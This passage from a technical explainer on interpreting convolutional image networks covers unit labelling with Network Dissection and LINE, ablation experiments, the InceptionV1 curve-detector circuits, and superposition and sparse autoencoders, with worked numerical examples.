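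Zhou and colleagues also compared the last convolutional layers of several networks by counting how many concepts had at least one matching unit. ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, InceptionV1 and AlexNet. This ranking partly reflects the number of units, since a layer with 2,000 units has more chances to match a concept than one with 256. VGG matched the most concepts per unit. Networks trained on scenes matched more concepts than those trained on ImageNet, perhaps because a scene contains several objects and recognising them helps to classify it.

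The next table gives the IoU of the best units for five concepts, among those that Bau and colleagues display on their project page. All three networks learned to classify scenes.

| Concept | ResNet | InceptionV1 | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 0.142 | 0.137 | 0.070 |
| Dog | 0.216 | 0.203 | 0.205 |
| Train | 0.293 | 0.145 | 0.126 |
| Plant | 0.126 | 0.139 | 0.086 |
| Aeroplane | 0.172 | 0.164 | 0.150 |

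Even in these selected examples, the outlines are far from perfect. Still, the networks' training labels covered only types of place, not dogs or trains.

A label describes a unit in one trained network, and further training can change what that unit detects. When Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued training it on scenes, 139 of the 256 units in its fifth layer kept their concept. One unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls. When a unit's concept changed, the old and new concepts often shared a colour or texture.

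### Are single units special?

Any direction in activation space might match concepts as well as a single unit does. A direction is a weighted sum of a layer's units, and a single unit is the case where all the other weights are zero. Earlier research had found no difference in interpretability between single units and random combinations of them.

Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the activations of AlexNet's fifth layer. With only two units, a 45-degree rotation replaces their activations a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2. Suppose a dog gives the activations (5, 0) and a wheel gives (0, 5). After the rotation, the dog gives about (3.5, −3.5) and the wheel about (3.5, 3.5). The first number no longer distinguishes the dog from the wheel, but no information is lost, because one can calculate a and b from the new pair. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to all 256 units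 at once, so every new direction mixed many units.

The rotated layer matched 80% fewer distinct concepts, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. But the rotated layer is just as useful for classification, because the next layer can undo the rotation with suitable weights. Zhou and colleagues confirmed this by retraining the layers above, which reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotated activations and 51.9% with the original ones.

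The test shows that neither good classification nor a long list of concepts is enough to produce the matches. One likely cause is the ReLU, which acts on each unit separately and so gives the units' own directions a role that random mixtures lack. Bau suggested to MIT News that networks are "trying to approximate getting a grandmother neuron", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. The experiment does not establish this, because it compared single units with random combinations, and well-chosen combinations may match concepts better than any single unit does.

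The rotation also showed that the patches that most strongly activate a unit can overstate how well it matches a concept. For some concepts, such as "head", the top patches for a random combination of units looked as consistent as those for a real unit, but the combination had a lower IoU over the whole collection because it responded less reliably to other heads.

### What a match leaves out

A unit can only match a concept that someone has labelled. If it detects something for which Broden has no label, it gets either a low score or the label of something similar. People described one fourth-layer unit in AlexNet as detecting horizontal lines, while its label from the method was "crosswalk". They described another as detecting windows, while its label was the texture "chequered". The human descriptions may also be wrong, and we can't tell from the patches alone which label fits better.

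The threshold discards 99.5% of a unit's activations, although the next layer receives all of them. A dog detector may respond weakly to many other things, and those weak responses would appear in a full tuning curve but not in its mask. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) therefore clusters a unit's activations by level and finds a label for each cluster, which can combine several concepts, as in "cat OR dog". For 50 random units in a network trained on ImageNet, the average IoU in the five clusters ranged from 0.05 to 0.16, so even these separate labels fit only loosely.

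A unit with a low IoU can still be a good detector of whole objects. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a VGG-16 that classifies scenes into 365 types. They used a higher share of the activations, the top 1%, and a separate network drew the concepts' masks. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Unit 150 matched "airplane" with an IoU of only 0.09, but its highest activation separated ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from the other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, the average of its accuracy on aeroplanes and on everything else.

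That is impressive for one unit in a network that had never received a label for aeroplanes, but it does not mean that a strong activation reliably indicates an aeroplane. If the unit missed 14.4% of aeroplane photographs and wrongly accepted 14.4% of all others, and all 1,000 classes were equally common, about 84 other photographs would pass the threshold for every aeroplane photograph that did.

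### Switching units off

In 2020, Bau and colleagues tested whether the VGG-16 used its concept units by setting the output of chosen units to zero, without retraining the network. They ranked the units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced the network's ability to tell ski resorts from other scenes. The four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. They ranked the units on training images and measured the effects on separate photographs, so the results are not just due to a lucky selection of units.

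| Units removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" (chance: 50%) | Accuracy on all 365 classes (chance: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All 492 others | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The accuracy on "ski resort" is a balanced accuracy too, so a network that never predicted "ski resort" would still score 50%. If the network rarely labels other scenes as ski resorts, the figures mean it recognised about 63% of ski resorts when intact, 28% without the four units and 7% without the twenty. The removals barely affected the other classes. With only those twenty units left, the network could still recognise most of the ski resorts it had recognised before, but hardly anything else.

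The same pattern held for the other classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced the accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing all the other units reduced it by only 3.6 points. This is good evidence that the network relies on a small group of units for each class, but weaker evidence for the units' labels, because the researchers chose the units by how much removing them reduced accuracy, not by the concepts they matched. The labels "snow" and "mountain" make sense for a ski resort, but a reader can find a plausible connection between many concepts and many scenes.

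The effect of a unit is easier to see in a network that produces images. Bau and colleagues also studied convolutional generators, which turn random numbers into pictures. In a generator trained on outdoor scenes with churches, switching off 20 units that matched "tree" removed more than half of the tree pixels. Other objects stayed in place, and the generator drew the parts of the buildings that the trees had hidden. Switching on 20 door units added doors to buildings, but not to trees or the sky. In both experiments, the concept used to select the units was the one that changed in the output, which supports the labels more directly.

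### Do selective units matter more?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, had reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with these results. They measured how strongly each unit favours one class:

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r),

where m is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and r is its average activation for all the other classes. If m is 6 and r is 2, the selectivity is 4/8 = 0.5. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1, and one that responds equally to every class scores 0.

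Morcos and colleagues then removed units one at a time and measured how much the network's performance fell. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the more selective a unit was, the less damage its removal tended to do (rank correlation −0.43). Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. They concluded that methods based on highly selective units, or on finding the input that most activates a single unit, may be misleading.

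They also found that networks which generalise well tend to depend less on individual units. Among 200 networks with the same design, all trained on CIFAR-10, the five that performed best on new images withstood losing units better than the five that performed worst. Networks that had memorised random labels were especially sensitive to this loss.

The selectivity index does not measure whether a unit matches a concept. Suppose a unit's average activation is 6 for each of the six animal classes in CIFAR-10 and 0 for each of the four vehicle classes. It is a perfect animal detector, but r is 30/9 = 3.3 and its selectivity is only 0.29. Morcos and colleagues point out that they did not measure selectivity for features, so their result does not directly contradict the idea that a snow unit or a wheel unit is useful.

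### Measuring the damage class by class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found a more basic explanation for the disagreement. Overall accuracy can barely change even when accuracy on a few classes falls sharply. When they removed one bed unit from an AlexNet that classifies scenes, overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. If every class has the same number of test images, the overall loss is the average of the losses on the 365 classes, so these two losses add only (23 + 15)/365, or about 0.1 points, to it.

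Removing a waterfall unit also reduced accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. More than half of the units in the fifth layer lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed, although none lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. Picking the worst result out of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat, because some classes will fall by chance. The gains on other classes give a rough idea of the size of this effect. They were slight, and the classes that improved had no meaningful connection with the removed unit.

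Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selective units matter less than others for overall accuracy. But removing a more selective unit causes a larger drop in accuracy for the class most affected. Both results can be true because a unit that helps recognise only bedrooms and hostels can be essential for those classes while barely affecting average accuracy.

They also examined whether the concepts a unit matches can predict which class will suffer most when the unit is removed. They trained a simple classifier on the units of three AlexNets and tested it on two others. Using only the IoU scores, it identified the right class out of 365 for 39% of the units. This addresses the weakness in the ski resort experiment, because the prediction starts from the concepts rather than the damage. However, the labels are limited, since they led to the wrong class for most units.

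As a control, the researchers removed random directions from the rotated layer. This damaged individual classes less than removing units did, so the rotation test and the removal test both indicate that the units' own directions are special.

### Could a network do without selective units?

The effect of removing one unit can understate its importance, because other units may provide the same information. Removing several units partly avoids this problem. When Zhou and colleagues removed units in the order that most reduced accuracy on a given class, that accuracy fell by about 28 points after five units and by more than 40 after ten. Removing random units had almost no effect.

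These experiments show what a trained network uses, but not what it would need if it had developed differently. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos tested this by penalising class selectivity during training. The networks did not need to learn selective units, and in some cases learning them made performance worse. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity matters for learning in the first few passes through the training data. Selectivity for something other than a class may also have different effects. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites an experiment in which removing units tuned to a particular orientation harmed accuracy more than removing less tuned ones.

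The class-by-class results are more relevant for explaining an existing network, because it may depend on its bed unit even if it could have solved the task without one. But the training experiments are a reason not to assume that the readable units are the network's most important part, or that another network will have similar ones.

### Labels written by other models

Network Dissection needs images in which someone has outlined the concepts. Newer methods use models that connect images and text, so the label can be almost any phrase. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which examines how to check labels with crowdsourced raters, describes several of these methods. Describe-and-Dissect uses language models to describe the images that most strongly activate a unit. Linear Explanations uses a weighted sum, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", to describe a unit that responds to several things.

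Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, search for a label by trial and error:

1. Start with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random.
2. Give these names and their scores to a language model, which proposes a new concept.
3. Have an image generator make five pictures of the concept.
4. Run the pictures through the network and use the unit's average activation as the concept's score.
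5. Repeat this ten times, then ask the language model for a broader concept that summarises the best three.
6. Choose the concept with the highest score.

For one unit, the starting list included "pool table" and "dumbbell". The search found "weightlifting", which scored higher than either. The final summary, "table-based exercise", scored lower. On average, 25% of the units had a winning label that the language model had proposed, rather than one from the original list.

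### How to check an automatic label

One common check uses new synthetic pictures of the labelled concept. Its score, called AUC, is the probability that a random picture of the concept activates the unit more than a random control image does, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. For 100 units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, LINE's labels had an average AUC of 0.97, while the three older methods scored between 0.85 and 0.88.

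But a label can have a high AUC and still be wrong about much of what the unit does. Suppose a unit responds equally to all dogs and has the label "poodle". If 20 of 1,000 control images show other dogs, a poodle activates the unit more than the remaining 980 and ties with the 20. The AUC is (980 + 10)/1,000 = 0.99, although "poodle" is much too narrow. Checking only the images that activate the unit most can instead miss that a label is too broad, since all of them would fit the label "animal".

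*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses these two kinds of error to test the measures themselves. The Missing Labels Test removes correct labels from a concept, and the Extra Labels Test adds incorrect ones. A good measure should give a worse score in both cases. AUC and checks based only on the highest activations each fail at least one test, and the researchers advise against relying on any of them alone. IoU responds to both errors, because a concept that is too narrow reduces the shared area and one that is too broad enlarges the combined area.

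Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore added a second check. They used a separate model to score how well each photograph in the whole dataset fitted the label, then correlated these scores with the unit's activations. For the ResNet-50, LINE's average correlation was only 0.08, though this was the best of the four methods. For a ResNet-50 trained on scenes, it was 0.04, behind Describe-and-Dissect's 0.06. Imprecise scores from the separate model probably lower the correlation, as does the fact that most photographs do not show the concept. Even so, a correlation of 0.08 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the activations. LINE looks for the concept with the highest average activation, so its labels mainly describe what activates a unit most strongly, as a feature visualisation does.

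The high AUC may also be partly due to using the same image generator for the search and the check. When Zaigrajew and colleagues used a different generator for the search, the scores fell but were still above those of the older methods.

Their third check removes the labelled object from a photograph and measures how the unit's activation changes. When an image editor removed a volcano from one photograph and a steam train from another, the corresponding units' activations fell almost to zero. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the rest of the scene stays the same. As with occlusion, however, the edit itself can be a source of error. The editor sometimes left the object in place or introduced errors elsewhere in the picture, so the researchers could not always tell whether the label or the edit was at fault. The check also does not show whether the network needs its volcano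 unit to recognise volcanoes.

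## How fully has any part of a network been worked out?

Automatic labelling describes thousands of units loosely. Starting in 2018, researchers at OpenAI instead spent months studying ten units of InceptionV1 in detail. These units, in the fifth layer from the input, mixed3b, respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each has a different preferred orientation, so an arch and a bowl activate different units. The units learned to detect curves even though InceptionV1 was trained only to label photographs.

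The work was part of a larger programme. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, based it on three claims, which they called speculative:

1. Features are the basic building blocks of a network, and people can study and understand them. A feature is a direction, though often just a single unit.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, and people can study and understand these too.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. They call this universality.

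"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" sees some value in stating strong claims that might be wrong. Its model is Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two survive in modern biology, but his account of how cells form was badly mistaken.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" supported its claim about features with examples from InceptionV1: the curve detectors, some units that respond to a change from fine to coarse patterns, and a unit that responds to dog heads facing in any direction. For circuits, it showed the weights between such units. For universality, it reported similar curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, and in networks trained on scenes, but described this evidence as anecdotal.

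The general claim about features is hard to refute. When a single unit responds to unrelated things, such as cats and cars, a defender can always reply that the real feature lies in some other direction. The curve detectors make a better test because a claim about ten particular units is much easier to prove wrong.

### Photographs at every level of activation

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) split the statement that certain units detect curves into several claims. The curve itself must cause the response, not something that tends to accompany curves. The units must respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, and must have no unrelated second function. Together, they must cover all orientations.

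Synthesised pictures of the units always showed curves, even when a diversity term rewarded differences between the pictures. But such pictures show only what activates a unit most strongly. Cammarata and colleagues therefore looked at how one of the units, number 379, responds to ImageNet photographs in general. They used its response before the ReLU, which averages about −200 and is positive only 11% of the time. The table describes photographs sampled at random from different parts of the unit's response range.

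| Response before the ReLU | Typical images |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves similar to the synthesised picture |
| Weakly positive | Curves that are too flat, slightly off the preferred orientation or otherwise imperfect |
| Near zero | Straight lines or no curve, and some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees off |

Many of the photographs in the top row showed clocks, so unit 379 might have been a clock detector. To find out what caused each response, the researchers multiplied every activation in the layer below by the weight connecting it to unit 379. For example, if two units have activations of 5 and 2 and weights of 3 and −4, they contribute 15 and −8 to a total response of 7. The researchers then synthesised an image of these contributions for each photograph. The images showed curves, which is good evidence that the unit was not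 a clock detector.

This calculation is more direct than most heat maps, because a unit's response before the ReLU is a weighted sum of the activations below it, but it is not quite exact for the curve detectors. *Zoom In* notes that their input passes through a small intermediate layer, and that multiplying the two sets of weights together ignores the ReLU between them.

Cammarata also took more than 800 photographs, with equal numbers from each band of the unit's activations. Without seeing the activations, he sorted the photographs by hand into four groups: curves of the right orientation, imperfect curves, curves of the wrong orientation and images without a curve. The groups corresponded well to different bands. When the unit responded strongly, the photograph nearly always showed a suitable curve.

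A curve did not reliably produce a strong response, because strong responses are extremely rare. Suppose that 90 out of 100 photographs with strong activations show a clear curve, and that 2% of 100,000 photographs with weak or zero activations do too. Then 2,000 of the 2,090 curves activate the unit weakly or not at all. The hand-sorted photographs showed a similar pattern, which Cammarata and colleagues attribute at least partly to labelling errors. They do not report what share of all curves the unit detects, because labelling errors would dominate the figure.

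Cammarata and colleagues instead weighted each activation by how often it occurs. An activation of 500 that occurs once in 1,000 cases adds 0.5 to the unit's average output, as much as an activation of 50 that occurs once in 100. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the output. Some of the remaining 45% came from photographs with faint curves that Cammarata had missed and saw only in the images of the contributions. The researchers suggest that the unit may detect curves better than people do in such cases. But these images are not an independent check, because the unit's weights form a curve, as described below, and its contributions may therefore look like one in almost any image that activates it. A second person who did not know the hypothesis could have sorted the same photographs.

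### Measuring a tuning curve

To compare the ten units, the researchers started with photographs that strongly activated one of them. They rotated the photographs in steps and recorded the activations of all ten units at each step. As the first unit's activation fell, the activation of the unit with the next orientation rose. Each unit's tuning curve was roughly bell-shaped, with its peak at the unit's preferred orientation.

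Photographs do not come with labels for orientation or radius, so Cammarata and colleagues also drew their own curves, as physiologists had done when testing cells in the visual cortex. The measurement is simple:

1. Draw an arc with a known curvature and orientation.
2. Run the drawing through the network and record each unit's activation.
3. Rotate the arc slightly and repeat until it has turned through 360 degrees.
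4. Plot each unit's activation against the orientation.
5. Change the curvature and start again.

If ten units divided the full circle evenly, their preferred orientations would be 36 degrees apart. In the photographs, a unit's response seems to fall to near zero about 45 degrees from its peak, so a typical curve would activate two or three units. The tuning is considerably narrower than that of the simple edge filter described earlier, which responds over 180 degrees. The overlap is useful because a curve midway between two preferred orientations activates both units about equally, and turning it by a few degrees raises one activation and lowers the other.

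The tuning curves are unevenly spaced. When the researchers plotted them around a circle, they found two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Other units in the layer, which respond to curves of two different orientations, help fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found additional curve detectors there with a sparse autoencoder.

The drawings, which were simple arcs, strongly activated the units, in some cases 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Filling in the shapes or changing their colours made little difference, and the units responded to a wide range of radii. Each unit responded to tighter arcs over a wider range of orientations, which makes geometrical sense because a full circle contains curves of every orientation and a straight line contains none.

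Straight edges at the right angle partly activated the units, so the units might have been responding to any shape with the right orientation. The researchers tested this with drawings of angles. An angle activated a unit when one side lined up with the unit's preferred curve, and most strongly when both sides together approximated the curve. The more the researchers rounded the corner, the more the unit activated. The units therefore respond more strongly the more closely a shape resembles a curve, with no sharp boundary between curves and other shapes.

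The units also proved fragile. In some places, a barely visible change in orientation or curvature altered the activation by several standard deviations. A tuning curve measured in coarse steps would miss this, and a picture of the preferred curve could not show it.

In the two layers before mixed3b, curve detectors also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, 180 degrees from the preferred orientation. Cammarata and colleagues call these weaker responses echoes. The curve detectors in mixed3b have no echoes. This difference is obvious in the tuning curves, where an echo appears as a second peak, but pictures made by gradient ascent would not reveal it because they would normally show only the preferred curve.

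Tuning curves can mislead as well, because they cover only the properties the experimenter chose to vary. Judged from drawings of arcs alone, unit 406 in the layer after mixed3b seemed to detect upward-facing curves but also responded, for no clear reason, at two other angles. Photographs showed that the unit responds to the tops of cups and pans viewed at an angle, so "tilted circle" describes it better than "curve".

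### Reading the weights

The weights show how the network produces these responses. Units in the first layers detect edges and fine stripes at particular angles. The network combines these units into simple line detectors, and then into better line detectors and small or early curve detectors. The curve detectors in mixed3b get their input mainly from line and early curve detectors in the layer below.

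The researchers could read these weights because they already knew what the units at both ends of each connection detect. A five-by-five grid of weights, one for each relative position, connects an early curve detector to a mixed3b curve detector of the same orientation. The positive weights in this grid form an arc, and the weights around them are close to zero or slightly negative. A mixed3b unit therefore responds when short pieces of curve lie at the right places along a longer one. The weights from early detectors of the opposite orientation are negative along the same arc.

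Suppose, for example, that the weights at three points along the arc are 2, 3 and 2 for the matching early detector and −2, −3 and −2 for the opposite one.

| Image | Matching early detector | Opposite early detector | Sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve of the right orientation | 4, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 28 | 28 |
| Curve of the opposite orientation | 0, 0, 0 | 4, 4, 4 | −28 | 0 |
| Texture with both kinds of curve everywhere | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 0 |

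Without the negative weights, the texture would activate the unit as strongly as a real curve. The example also explains why curves of the wrong orientation produced the most negative responses in the photographs.

The same pattern of weights recurs throughout the family, rotated to match each unit's orientation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe this with a formula from group theory:

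f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Here x is an image and f(x) is the list of the ten curve detectors' activations. On the left side of the equation, g rotates the image by one step, and on the right side it moves each activation to the next unit in the family. The equation holds only approximately because the detectors are unevenly spaced. The researchers illustrated the pattern with four curve detectors 90 degrees apart, chosen for their clean weights, so the rest of the family is probably less tidy.

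This symmetry greatly reduces the work, since someone who understands one curve detector largely understands the other nine. It also led Olah and colleagues to train a new network in which they forced half the units to come in sets of 16 rotated copies. They made no effort to tune it and its accuracy was very poor, but it still learned curve detectors, along with several other families known from InceptionV1. This supports the idea that curve detectors are a natural solution, because the design imposed the rotated copies but not the pattern being copied.

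Circuits in later layers can also be understood. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues traced two parallel pathways through several layers, one for dog heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each pathway has negative weights to the other, which sharpens the contrast between them. A later unit has positive weights from both, so it responds to heads facing either way. The researchers had expected something cruder, such as a unit that responds to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

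These accounts describe the large weights. Each curve detector also has many smaller connections, and *Zoom In* concedes that the roles of many of them are unknown.

### Setting the weights by hand

If the account of the curve circuit is right, people should be able to build the circuit from it. *Zoom In* treats this as a general test of whether people understand a circuit, along with predicting the effects of editing its weights. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the circuit by setting all the weights of a small network by hand, from the edge detectors up to the curve detectors. On the same drawn curves, the activations of the hand-made units approximated those of the originals across a range of radii and orientations.

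The hand-made version left out much of what makes the originals work on photographs, where curves come in many colours and textures. The researchers therefore also replaced the trained units in InceptionV1 with their own and measured how well the network performed. Neel Nanda writes in *200 COP in MI*, a list of research problems, that this "(mostly)" recovered the original performance. He gives no figure, and he also asks how much performance a better copy, such as one that handles colour, could recover.

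The size of the original loss would matter. Overall accuracy often barely changes when a few units stop working, as the experiments with the bed unit showed, so recovering most of a small loss would reveal little about the other classes or about rare images. The comparison on drawn curves is more informative because it tests the units' behaviour directly over a wide range of stimuli. It shows that the mechanism the researchers describe is enough to produce the tuning, but does not rule out that the trained weights also do other things.

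### How representative are the curve detectors?

Cammarata and colleagues chose curves partly for convenience. Artificial curves are easy to draw, the units are only a few layers from the pixels, and their job is a modest step beyond edge detection, which hardly anyone disputes. Even so, the study took months, when the researchers had expected it to take a week. They say that the basics were clear at first glance and that the extra months revealed finer structure. This suggests that a quick look can show roughly what a unit does, but the finer structure included the fragility and the echoes, which matter for predicting what the unit will do.

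Units that respond to less obvious patterns have also proved understandable. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen units in mixed3a that respond to fine patterns on one side and coarse patterns on the other. Nobody had expected them, but they make sense in retrospect because an object in focus often stands in front of a blurred background. This answers the objection that researchers find only what they expect. It is weaker evidence that the methods work everywhere, because these units also belong to an early layer and come in rotated copies. Rotated copies become less common in the middle layers, where mirror-image pairs are more typical. Suitable stimuli also become harder to draw. A line of code can draw an arc, but for the dog-head unit *Zoom In* suggests using a three-dimensional model of a dog.

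In a 2021 call for research proposals, Chris Olah estimated that researchers had reverse engineered about 30% of InceptionV1's units. This was far more than for any other network, and he wrote that nobody fully understood any nontrivial network. The largest circuit anyone had worked out was the curve circuit, which contains about 50,000 of InceptionV1's several million parameters, or about one per cent. Ten units took months to work out, so the rest of the 30% cannot have been studied nearly as closely.

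Olah thought the main weakness of the approach was that it might not extend to large models. He thought one promising remedy was to find more regularities like the rotated copies, which can simplify a circuit in the early layers by a factor of up to 50. A 50-fold simplification would reduce the curve circuit's 50,000 parameters to about 1,000 independent ones. It was an open question whether the upper layers contain regularities that simplify circuits as much.

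### Extracting circuits automatically

Later researchers tried to save labour by finding circuits automatically. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) removes connections from a network while preserving the activations of one chosen unit. The remaining connections are a candidate for that unit's circuit. For one unit that responds to arcs, the researchers extracted a smaller circuit that preserved the unit's response to selected images, then measured the circuit's tuning with drawn arcs of different sizes and rotations. The smaller circuit still responded to arcs of different sizes but had lost sensitivity at some rotations. The unit therefore seems to respond to different rotations through partly separate sets of connections, which fits the idea that networks assemble shapes from simpler curves and lines.

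The same approach can extract a circuit for a whole class. The score in this work, circuit substitution accuracy, measures how well the circuit replaces the original output unit. Andrade (2025) reports circuits that averaged 90.9% of the full network's score. In *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, a median of 5% of the connections reached 85% of the full score. The score typically peaked at 188% of the full network's, with 13.3% of the connections. The researchers suspect that inhibition settles conflicts between competing pathways in the full network, and that pruning removes some of the interference. If so, the pruned circuit is a better detector for its class but a poor description of how the intact network behaves, because a faithful circuit would also reproduce the network's mistakes.

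A small circuit may also depend on parts of the network outside it. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested this on circuits from CLIP by keeping only the circuit's features and replacing everything else with noise. The result was close to removing everything, and no better than keeping a random circuit of the same size. The researchers then restored other features in order of activation. Raising the share of retained features from 3% to 4% increased the recovered output from about 50% to 98% of its normal value. A diagram of the extracted circuit alone would therefore have left out features that the output needed. The test used a transformer, so convolutional networks may behave differently, but any circuit diagram that shows only the largest weights could have the same problem.

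Extracted circuits are also much less thoroughly understood than the curve circuit. A computer can identify within minutes which connections matter for "goldfish", but people still have to work out what the units in the circuit detect and how the weights combine them.

### Curves in other networks, and a different view of the family

Universality has gained some support since 2020. *Zoom In* warned that similar activations are weak evidence, because a fur detector and a dog detector would be highly correlated without being the same. Finding the same features connected by the same pattern of weights would be better evidence. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found something close to this in a transformer, where line detectors combine into a curve detector, and further lines and curves combine into a detector of more complex curves. Because a transformer's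 design is very different from InceptionV1's, this suggests that networks build curves from lines more because of the images than because of convolution. However, this evidence covers only one family of simple shapes, and simple shapes are where we would most expect networks to agree.

*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) returned to the curve detectors of InceptionV1 and questioned whether the ten units are the right parts to describe. It repeated the measurement with drawn curves, using a method that groups features into blocks instead of treating each one separately. Each unit, like each feature from an ordinary sparse autoencoder, covers only a narrow range of orientations, but a single block covered every orientation. A block can do this because two numbers, such as cos θ and sin θ, are enough to specify any orientation θ.

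The method also found a component that cycles twice as the curve turns once, like cos 2θ and sin 2θ. These have the same values at θ and θ + 180 degrees, so a unit that draws on them responds equally to a curve and to the same curve rotated by 180 degrees. *Structuring Sparsity* uses this to explain why some families of curve detectors repeat after half a turn. On this account, the ten units sample a continuous quantity at ten points. Their tuning curves remain correct, but the feature they share needs at least two dimensions, so it does not fit the definition in *Zoom In* of a feature as a single direction.

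## Does each unit do one job?

Unit 55 of mixed4e (usually written 4e:55), in the seventh of InceptionV1's nine main blocks, is harder to describe than the curve detectors near the bottom of the network. Olah and colleagues made it a textbook example of a polysemantic unit, one that responds to several seemingly unrelated things, because it activated strongly for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* dates its discovery to 2017, so it is probably the unit mentioned earlier whose synthesised pictures showed cats, foxes and cars.

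Polysemantic units make circuits harder to interpret. If 4e:55 connects to a later unit with a weight of 2, that weight may help the later unit recognise cats, cars, both, or something the two have in common. *Toy Models of Superposition*, quoted in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, describes an "ideal" classifier in which each unit would respond to one visual feature, such as the colour red, a left-facing curve or a dog's snout.

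The leading explanation for polysemantic units has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. Olah recalled in *The Next Five Hurdles* that he would once have called superposition the most important open problem in the field. In October 2026, one of his co-authors on the 2020 work argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 and that unit 4e:55 does one job.

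### Three features in two units

The smallest useful example of superposition has two units and three features. The units' responses before the ReLU are a and b, which can be negative. Each feature is an arrow of length 1 in the plane of a and b, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart. "Cat" is (0.5, 0.87), "car" is (0.5, −0.87) and "flower" is (−1, 0). To read a feature, the next layer multiplies a and b by the coordinates of that feature's arrow and adds the products, so the reading for "cat" is 0.5a + 0.87b.

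| In the image | a | b | "Cat" reading | "Car" reading | "Flower" reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Car | 0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Flower | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The next layer's ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so a feature that occurs alone is recovered exactly. When two features occur together, each has a reading of 0.5 instead of 1. When all three do, they cancel out and every reading is 0, as if the image contained none of them. Storing features this way therefore works well only if they seldom occur together.

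Storing more features in the same units makes the errors worse. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes two units that hold five concepts and warns that two of the concepts together might be mistaken for a third. Suppose the five arrows are evenly spaced, 72 degrees apart. A single feature then gives each of its neighbours a reading of 0.31, which a ReLU does not remove unless the network first subtracts a constant. If two features that are not neighbours are present, each reads only 0.19, while the absent feature between them reads 0.62.

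Someone who studied these units one at a time would learn nothing useful. In the example with three features, unit a gives 0.5 for a cat and 0.5 for a car, much as 4e:55 seemed to respond to both. Only the sign of b separates them. A picture synthesised to maximise a would probably mix cats with cars, since the two together give the highest value in the table, and switching the unit off would damage the recognition of both. We can't learn how the network treats cats or cars from this pairing, because it is arbitrary. If all three arrows turn by 120 degrees, and the next layer's weights turn with them, every reading stays the same, but unit a now responds equally to cars and flowers.

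### Sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1

If superposition is the cause, the remedy is to find the arrows and study those instead of the units. A sparse autoencoder attempts this by rewriting the list x of a layer's activations as

x ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where c is a constant list, each d is a feature's direction and each f says how active that feature is. Training reduces the error of this approximation plus a penalty, which is a coefficient λ times the sum of the feature activations. The penalty is what steers the autoencoder towards the arrows. To describe the cat in the table by the two units separately takes a total activation of 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37, whereas a feature that points along the "cat" arrow needs only 1.

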